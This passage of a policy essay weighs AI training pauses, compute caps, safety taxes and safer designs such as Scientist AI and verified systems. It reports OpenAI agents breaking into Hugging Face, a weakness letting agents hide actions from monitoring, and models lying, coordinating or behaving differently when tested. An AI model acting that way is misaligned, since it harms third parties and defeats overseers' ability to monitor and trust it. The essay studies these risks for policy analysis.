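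OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much that care slows its work. Its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If the total supply of computing power is fixed, the models can do only five-sixths of the work they could do without monitoring. Over 150 days, that would mean losing 25 days of work, the same amount lost to the two pauses. The monitoring would therefore cause no net delay if it prevented two such pauses every five months.

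OpenAI had two pauses in the first ten and a half months of 2026, which is too few to meet that test. But it expects to need more, and the calculation leaves out the delay to the largest run and the harm to Hugging Face and others. On the other hand, some work continued during the pauses, so OpenAI lost less than 25 full days of work. The result is close enough that Parrack could be right, but one company's record isn't enough to be sure.

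The second incident is harder for Parrack to explain. It came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, when the company had already slowed down and strengthened its defences. The immediate cause was a configuration error, which a company can make at any speed. Parrack could answer that OpenAI had slowed down too briefly to find the remaining weaknesses. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

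His argument also depends on accidents forcing companies to stop. OpenAI chose to stop, under pressure from politicians and the press, but a more reckless company might have kept training and overtaken it. Fines, lawsuits or mandatory shutdowns after an accident would make the steadier pace more profitable by taking away the reckless company's advantage.

### Who would gain from a freeze

By September the heads of several leading AI companies had said they supported a slowdown, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. Smaller companies saw a threat to their business. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, another AI company, urged scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position.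 Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that firms locked out of a market must sell themselves to a leader or close.

Whether smaller firms would be locked out depends on the form of the limit. Suppose one company is six months behind another. If both must stop where they are, the gap lasts as long as the freeze. If the rule instead sets a ceiling at the leader's current level, the follower can reach it in about six months and then compete on price. Smaller firms therefore have a strong case against a freeze and a much weaker one against a ceiling, though they might still struggle to pay for the computing power needed to reach it.

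The 2026 pauses did not protect any company's lead, because OpenAI stopped training while most of its competitors were free to continue. Smaller companies had more time to catch up.

In September, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that subscribers will get slower improvements as a result. In effect, they are suing over *V* − *S*, the gap between the better models and the ones they can still use.

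American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, but a company may slow down on its own. The consumers suing would therefore have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it, and OpenAI's pauses look like responses to its own accidents. The lawsuit could still discourage cooperation on safety by making companies wary of discussing a common pace. A government limit would carry less of this legal risk.

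Unlike the quotas that let CFC producers charge more, a halt to AI training would create no shortage, because companies could still sell as much access to existing models as their computers allowed. DuPont had a commercial interest in the ozone treaty, and the treaty was still worth having. An AI company's interest in a freeze is likewise a good reason to examine the freeze's terms, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

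### From weeks to years

A pause of a few weeks can cost a company little because it has other products to sell. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and had several cheaper models ready to follow. If a limit lasted for years, companies would run out of finished models to release. Investors would also stop expecting training to resume soon, and might refuse to pay for data centres that companies could no longer fill.

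OpenAI also chose which work to stop and when to resume it. It could protect its most valuable projects and end the pause once the delay became too expensive. Under a binding limit, a company might have to give up a project just when it looked most promising. Customers would also have fewer alternatives. In October, a customer disappointed with OpenAI could buy from Anthropic, but a national limit would apply to both companies.

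A binding limit could cause smaller losses than a voluntary pause for two reasons. If it applied to every rival, it would remove most of the loss relative to competitors. A long limit would also give researchers time and a reason to develop substitutes. The rise in patents on CFC replacements became clear only about two years after the Montreal Protocol, whereas OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days.

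## Safer AI designs as substitutes

A safer AI design can substitute for a restricted system only if it does the job people wanted that system for, does so at a cost they can bear, and lacks the property that made the system dangerous.

CFC replacements could protect the ozone layer because a CFC's usefulness and its harm came from different properties. A refrigerant cools by evaporating and condensing at convenient temperatures, while the damage to ozone came from chlorine. HFC-134a contains no chlorine and boils at −26°C, close to CFC-12's −30°C.

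In AI, the useful abilities may not be so easy to separate from the dangerous ones. An agent that can work for a week without supervision and get round obstacles is worth more to a company or an army than one that stops to ask at every step. The same abilities helped OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that the systems with the most impact will be fully autonomous, because companies have economic reasons to reduce human oversight.

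Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is possible to separate a model's knowledge from hidden goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces this behaviour to how developers train models. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. If this is the cause, a different kind of training might keep the knowledge and leave out the hidden goals.

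### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

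LawZero would label the training data to separate facts from claims. It would record a measured temperature as a fact, but for a newspaper's forecast it would record only the fact that the newspaper made it. The Predictor would then have to estimate whether the forecast was true, instead of learning to imitate the newspaper's writing.

Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so training would give it no direct incentive to make its own predictions come true. LawZero compares a predictor that did this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make himself right.

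For harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations, and the Predictor averages over them:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where X is the answer and z is each possible explanation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a certain protein causes a disease. A drug that blocks the protein has a 50% chance of working if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The drug's overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. A Predictor that said 60% when asked directly would contradict itself, and training would penalise the contradiction. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary language models broke even simpler rules of probability.

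A guardrail then decides whether to release the answer. Suppose a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause serious harm. The system compares that risk with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer.

### LawZero's safety theorem

LawZero's latest theoretical result came out in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

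probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They group the Predictors that training could start from by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. The mistakes may not be independent, since a single blind spot about manipulation could cause all 10,000, but the theorem doesn't assume independence.

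The proof assumes that C is limited, and the rest is simple algebra. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that someone builds around the Predictor.

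So far Scientist AI is mostly a plan. In late November 2026, LawZero's research list contained no test of a trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would check the actions of models such as Claude and Gemini and block any that looked too risky. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero employee mentions a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude only as a possible final step. The first products would therefore make existing agents safer without replacing them.

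A full Scientist AI could probably do much of the valued scientific work, such as making forecasts and suggesting hypotheses, but it could not run a company's software projects on its own. If most of the value lies in autonomy, as in Sytsma's comparison of agents with tools, this is a large loss.

The running cost is unknown. If the Predictor averaged over 20 explanations, it would need about 40 estimates instead of one, and the guardrail's two questions about harm might each need about 40 more. LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim may be true of the Predictor's answers, but it doesn't cover the extra computing or the lost autonomy.

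### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach a goal and having ordinary software carry out each answer. For example, the software might ask which command is most likely to open a locked network, run it, report the result and ask again. Bengio's original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes this danger. *From AGI to ASI* argues that any question-answering system in a persistent world is already an agent, though a limited one that acts only through text.

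LawZero proposes a guardrail that would check each question and reply for harm. This would stop many customers from misusing the AI, but an army with its own copy could remove the guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

The design would be useful even if people built agents with it. Their goal would be written in software that an inspector could read, and the Predictor underneath should have no hidden goal. That would reduce the risk of accidentally losing control of an agent, but it would do little to reassure a rival who feared a deliberate attack.

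### Narrow scientific systems

AlphaFold is a working example of a much narrower design. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence, compares it with related sequences from other organisms and predicts the protein's shape. Its developers trained the second version on about 170,000 known structures, using 128 processor cores for about 11 days. A compute cap aimed at frontier models would almost certainly allow a training run of that size.

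AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, and it can't plan an escape or write a phishing email. But finding a drug involves much more than knowing a protein's shape. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that closing the loop between hypothesis and experiment requires AI that can reason for days to months and learn from slow, costly and ambiguous results. In Zitnik's scheme, people still choose which experiments to pursue, so a laboratory could use narrow tools and have its scientists do more of the reasoning, although it would work more slowly.

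Narrow systems can also be misused. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, changed a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would have been much harder than designing them. But the experiment shows that removing general ability reduces the risk of losing control more than it reduces the risk of misuse.

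*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a non-agentic general model to create training data for narrow ones, leaving out skills such as hacking and persuasion. It warns that several narrow agents with complementary skills might still work together against people's interests.

For armed forces, a narrow system that guides drones or analyses satellite images might meet most of their needs. They would then have a good substitute, but their rivals would have much the same reason to worry as before.

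### Systems with mathematical guarantees

Other researchers want proof that a system is safe before anyone uses it. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose using AI to discover how to do a task and then extracting the method from the neural network as an ordinary program. In Finke's summary, the program would come with a mathematical proof that it met its safety requirements. A simple program can check a proof even if finding it was very hard, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

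*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing safety into three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it won't. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin affects blood sugar, the specification would set a safe range, and the verifier would check that the pump kept the patient's blood sugar within that range.

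This could work well for pumps, traffic lights and some other narrow machines, but general AI is much harder. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. A frontier model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to turn most of what it does into a readable program.

Writing the specification may be harder than finding the proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a perfect list of unacceptable behaviour could be impossibly long. A proof is also only as good as its world model. For example, if the model of the patient is wrong, a medical pump can meet every requirement and still cause harm.

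Supporters of guarantees can reasonably reply that AI could do much of the work of finding proofs, so 20 years of human labour may be a poor guide to how much work future proofs will take. They can also reply that a partial guarantee can be useful. A proof that a program can't send data outside a laboratory would be valuable even if nobody could prove that its scientific advice was right. Scientist AI's guardrail takes a looser approach and blocks an action if any plausible reading of the safety rules makes it too risky. That is easier to apply than a proof, but it depends on good estimates from the Predictor.

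### One model at two safeguard levels

Two of the largest AI companies already sell restricted versions of very capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use. It did the same with their successors on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, refuses advanced cyber requests.

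Fable 5 screens requests with classifiers, programs that sort text by subject. *Behold Mythos!* reports that they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and requests for help building frontier AI. The user then gets either a refusal or an answer from an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a message explaining the switch.

At first, Anthropic planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped this plan within 48 hours after strong objections. Hidden limits would have made the model a worse substitute, because a programmer who got a bad answer couldn't have known whether the model was unable to help or had been limited.

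Most customers lose little from these restrictions on use. But the restrictions don't limit development. Anthropic still trained the complete model and released a better one within three months. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* called GPT-6.2 Astra the company's most powerful frontier model. The classifiers may make it harder for outsiders to use Fable to build a rival model, but they don't stop Anthropic from using Mythos for its own research.

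The dangerous abilities therefore remain inside the company. Anyone who stole the model would get them, and they could cause an accident during testing, as happened at Hugging Face. If a government had access to the unrestricted version, its rivals would gain nothing from the public version's refusals. Restricted releases are a good substitute if the concern is misuse by ordinary customers, but a poor one if it is loss of control or an arms race.

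### Measured safety taxes

The *safety tax* is the added expense, delay or loss of performance from using a safer system instead of the least restricted one. The best measurements are for safeguards added to existing models.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical and biological weapons and similar dangers. On 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs less compute. It checks every exchange with a small classifier and uses a more compute-intensive one only when the exchange looks suspicious.

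In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open model that had learned to reason through difficult problems, trained it further on examples of safe behaviour, and measured how much performance it lost on mathematics and science tests.

| Safeguard | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more computation; refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% of ordinary requests refused; 40 times less computation than an earlier design |
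| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, 2026 | Extra computation equal to about 20% of what the agents use |
| Training on short refusals | Average test score down from 63% to 32% |
| Training on refusals with reasoning | Average test score down from 63% to 56% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, while the gentler training left about half of them. The results show that a crude safeguard can destroy much of a model's value, but they come from one fairly small model and simple methods, so they don't show what the leading companies lose.

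The averages also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all the refusals fall on biologists, who make 1% of the requests. The biologists then have 5% of their requests refused, while no one else has any refused. Something similar may be happening in programming. Linford (2026), in *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools have begun refusing to help owners reverse-engineer their own devices. Knowing how a device works helps people repair it but also break into it, and a classifier can't easily tell which the user intends.

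None of these figures measures the safety tax of replacing an agent with a Scientist AI or a formally verified system, because neither exists at the frontier. That tax would mainly be the work the replacement couldn't do.

### If rivals choose the stronger system

Even a good substitute may lose if a competitor can use something stronger. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio concedes most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents because of the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs. An army has another reason to prefer them, because a safer design that did 90% of the job could still lose to a rival's that did all of it. The relative loss, *R*, could therefore be large even when the safety tax was small.

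LawZero's plan to begin with a guardrail partly answers this, because a company could keep its agents and give up only the actions that the guardrail blocked. Buyers may also choose safer designs where mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital might reject a stronger system that occasionally deceives its users in favor of a weaker one that reports its uncertainty. But a general who expects to lose a war without the stronger system is unlikely to make the same choice. Before adopting a safer design, militaries would need an agreement that also bound their rivals and a way to check compliance.

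The scale of safer designs is another problem. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training one will take resources on the scale of today's frontier models. LawZero started with about $40 million, but has since announced a donation of computing from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). If a treaty capped the scale of agents, their guardrails could be smaller too. But a Scientist AI meant to replace a forbidden model might itself exceed the cap, in which case the treaty would need an exemption for it.

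### Whether a limit would induce safer designs

Dugoua's patent counts indicate that limits on CFCs led companies to develop substitutes. A limit on AI would lead companies to develop safer designs only if it rewarded safety. The Montreal Protocol controlled chemicals because they damaged ozone, so a company could escape the limit by selling a chemical that did no such damage. A compute cap restricts all large models alike, so a company could raise its profits by getting more ability out of the same computation, whether or not the resulting model was safer.

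States could change this by promising to raise the cap for designs that met a safety standard. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any such condition, whatever its original purpose. Induced substitutes arise this way, but the condition also gives companies a reason to pass the test without removing the danger. A laboratory could measure a refrigerant's chlorine content, which was the same whether or not anyone was testing it. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

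AI researchers also have less to start from than chemists had in 1987. Nobody yet knows whether a non-agentic system can match an agent at most valuable work. A replacement might bring a new danger, as HFCs did by warming the climate. A Predictor with no goals of its own could still give a terrorist excellent advice if someone removed its guardrail.

The leading AI companies could nevertheless do what DuPont did. They have the computing power and researchers to train a Scientist AI, which LawZero lacks, and they could sell it in a market the treaty had closed to their old models. They would need to believe that the limit would last and that governments would approve the new design. Anthropic's classifiers are a small encouraging example. The company's own policy required stronger protection before it could sell models that might help people make weapons, and within about a year its researchers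 had made that protection much cheaper. But they were improving a filter on a model they could keep developing, which is much easier than replacing the model.

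## Using existing and more efficient models under a compute cap

States could set a compute cap in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty built around such a cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

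### The MIRI draft agreement

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because they expect training methods to improve.

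To prevent secret training, the draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. People could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making chips under supervision. Developers could also build specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and some of these systems could be exempt from the cap.

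Finke considers when states should raise a cap like this one. Approval by safety experts would track the danger fairly well, but states might not accept their judgement. An expiry date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A long period without accidents is weak evidence that a higher cap would be safe, because models trained under the current cap may be less dangerous than the ones it prevented.

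Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly how long it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre.

### Wider use of existing models

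The simplest substitute for a forbidden model is an existing one. Rodriguez claims in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people are far from making full use of today's models. Adoption figures provide a rough check on this claim.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit. If the other companies could eventually gain as much on average, 63% of the potential benefit would still be unrealized. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's research on programmers suggests a higher share. It found that the rise in software releases was only a sixth of the largest rise in coding activity, so if companies could turn all the extra code into products, about five-sixths of the gain would still be unrealized.

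Both calculations are crude. The survey figure doesn't show how large the effects on profit were, and companies that haven't benefited yet may have less to gain. Downloads didn't rise with software releases, so there may be no demand for some of the missing software. Still, more than half of the value of existing models has plausibly yet to be realized. If half of the extra growth expected in the survey of economists came from wider use of existing models, the cost of a one-year delay in frontier training would fall from about $6 trillion to $3 trillion.

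Falling prices should make more uses of AI worthwhile. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 next year, and companies could use AI for some work that is worth less than $100 to them.

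Competition and cheaper hardware caused part of the fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that, excluding both, the improvement is about 3 times a year. The MIRI draft would slow even this, because it would restrict research on better ways of both training and running models.

Governments could also encourage the shift to existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too risky. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI faster.

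### The need for more reliable models

A sceptic could reply that companies are waiting for models they can trust, rather than being slow to adopt AI. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A small improvement in reliability could therefore add a lot of value, and a cap might delay it.

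But a company doesn't always need a new model to get this improvement. If an automatic check caught nine in ten errors and the model redid that work, a 99% success rate would rise to about 99.9%. Such checks are often possible in programming and bookkeeping. They are much harder in law or medicine, where finding a mistake may take as long as doing the work.

More capable models aren't always more dependable either, which is partly why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

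Further training could make existing models more reliable, but the MIRI draft would limit it to 10²³ FLOP, only 0.1% of the compute used to train the largest models. That could be a serious restriction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from OpenAI's data that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. The sceptic is therefore right about long, unsupervised jobs, but has a weaker case for work that someone can check easily.

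### Estimates of efficiency gains

Another way to replace a forbidden model is to train a better one with the permitted amount of computation. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, it gives a threefold efficiency gain. At a gain of *g* times a year, the time needed to match a 100-fold increase in computation is

years = ln 100 / ln *g*

| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Years to match 100 times the compute | Years if progress is half as fast |
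|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The first stage of training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | Progress among the most capable models | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 (median) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | The same, as a weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Half as fast means half the progress on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 3 times would take two years instead of one.

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate excludes improvements in post-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement both use this figure.

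*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at 6 by assuming that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much computation helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* was 0.168. Better methods therefore helped as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range was 1 to 50, mainly because *k* is so uncertain. Scher points out that the estimate of *k* relies on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

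Scher's own figures of 16 and 60 measure how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that another model already has. For each of several levels of ability, he measured how quickly the least computation used to reach it fell. The results ranged from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another. A commenter argued that this range showed the method was unreliable. When Scher removed two models the commenter had questioned, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 60 to 44. His overall estimate is 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

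Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that AI models become about 10 times more efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At a rate of 10 times a year, a 100-fold gain takes two years.

The right estimate depends on where states set the cap. MIRI's cap is about a hundredth of the largest existing runs, so a 100-fold gain in efficiency would let developers legally train a model as good as today's best. The estimates for catching up apply here, because developers could use today's models to create training data and find out which methods work. They might achieve this gain in only one or two years, but people would already have today's models, so the main benefit would be lower prices.

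If states set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, a 100-fold efficiency gain would produce abilities that no existing model has. Developers would have no better model to copy, so a gain of threefold or sixfold a year is a more suitable estimate. Progress would still be slower than without a cap. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, which combines with a threefold efficiency gain to give a 15-fold yearly improvement. Under a fixed cap, a developer would get only the threefold gain, or about 40% as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

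The highest estimate, a 60-fold improvement in efficiency each year, can't hold for long. At that rate, efficiency would be 780 million times higher after five years, and 16 H100s could match today's largest training runs in about eight seconds.

### Whether the gains need larger experiments

The estimates come from years when training runs kept growing. Under a cap, researchers would have to find improvements without testing them at larger scales. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined how much computation it took to develop 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concluded that a compute cap alone was unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. But among innovations that used significant computation, the amount required had doubled each year, so a fixed cap could become a bigger obstacle over time. Barnett also helped write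 the MIRI draft, and his conclusion supports its case for restricting research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a larger slowdown. It compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such gains scale-dependent, meaning that they change with the amount of computation.

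Much of the past improvement may therefore have come from using a few old inventions at larger scales. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, this source of improvement would end. But the researchers had to extrapolate from tiny experiments to models many thousands of times larger.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also links the discovery of better methods to growth in computation. In its model, halving that growth would halve growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. However, the model assumes that spending on computation drives the discovery of better methods, so it can't show whether researchers could find them without that spending.

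Developers also need computing power to apply a discovery. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* notes that a company with a tenth of the computing power can train models with a new method only a tenth as fast. MIRI's cap would be less restrictive in this respect, because it limits the size of each run, not the number of runs. A company with a large data centre could still run many experiments within the cap at once, if inspectors approved them.

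There is also some evidence that progress can continue without larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that models improved over the year before its February 2026 article although training computation grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Progress at half the earlier pace therefore seems a reasonable cautious assumption. If efficiency tripled every two years instead of every year, it would still improve about 16-fold during Finke's five-year agreement. At the full pace, it would improve 243-fold, and a fixed cap would restrict capabilities much less by the end than at the start.

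### Why efficiency makes a cap cheaper and weaker

A more efficient permitted model is a better substitute, so it lowers the net cost of restraint. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much compute was used to train it. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in nine days, outside any monitored facility.

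Better training methods can make a permitted AI model more like a forbidden one, whereas cheaper ways of making CFC substitutes didn't make the substitutes more like CFCs.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict efficiency research as well as computation. They say that without such restrictions, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A discovery could also make the cap ineffective with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

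If the cap worked, general-purpose models would stop improving and prices would fall more slowly. States would have to rely on existing models and specialised systems. A government that expected large gains from better general-purpose AI would then see the cap as a much greater sacrifice.

It would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a better way to train a drug-discovery system might also help someone train a general-purpose model.

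The draft could allow some efficiency research under supervision, since it distinguishes between controlled and prohibited research. Supervisors might permit work that only made existing models cheaper to run. Even that could be risky, because some methods improve a finished model's results by using more computation on each problem, and lower running costs would make those methods more practical.

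### A falling cap or a limit on capability

States could instead lower the cap as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year and the cap fell by the same factor, developers could train models of roughly constant ability for less money each year. Lowering the cap this way would let prices keep falling without permitting more dangerous models, preserving part of the value that a ban on efficiency research would remove.

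However, the right rate is very uncertain. If methods improved sixfold a year, a cap that fell threefold each year would still let effective computation double annually, or grow 32-fold in five years. If methods improved only twofold, the best new models that developers could legally train would get worse. States could avoid some of these errors by reviewing the rate each year, but they would have to agree on the evidence. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately, but after 30 days either the United States or China could block the change.

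Verification would also get harder. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. Sixteen H100s could exceed that in just over three days, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

A limit on capability wouldn't need such adjustments. Finke's examples include bans on AI that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has defined these levels in a way that developers couldn't exploit, and states may disagree about which abilities are valuable enough to keep. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

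On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a compromise in which companies would agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Developers would agree not to go past a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki didn't propose a specific level.

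Better training methods usually lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would count many of the efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. A developer could also measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit. But perplexity misses most of what post-training adds. According to thezvi, OpenAI's perplexity measurements barely changed between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed almost all of that progress. Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies because their models divide text into pieces in different ways.

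States could use both limits on computation and tests of ability, since computation is easier to check before training and the tests are more informative afterwards. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could lower the cap based on the results. But the first model to show that the cap was too high would already exist, and a state that had secretly copied it could keep using it.
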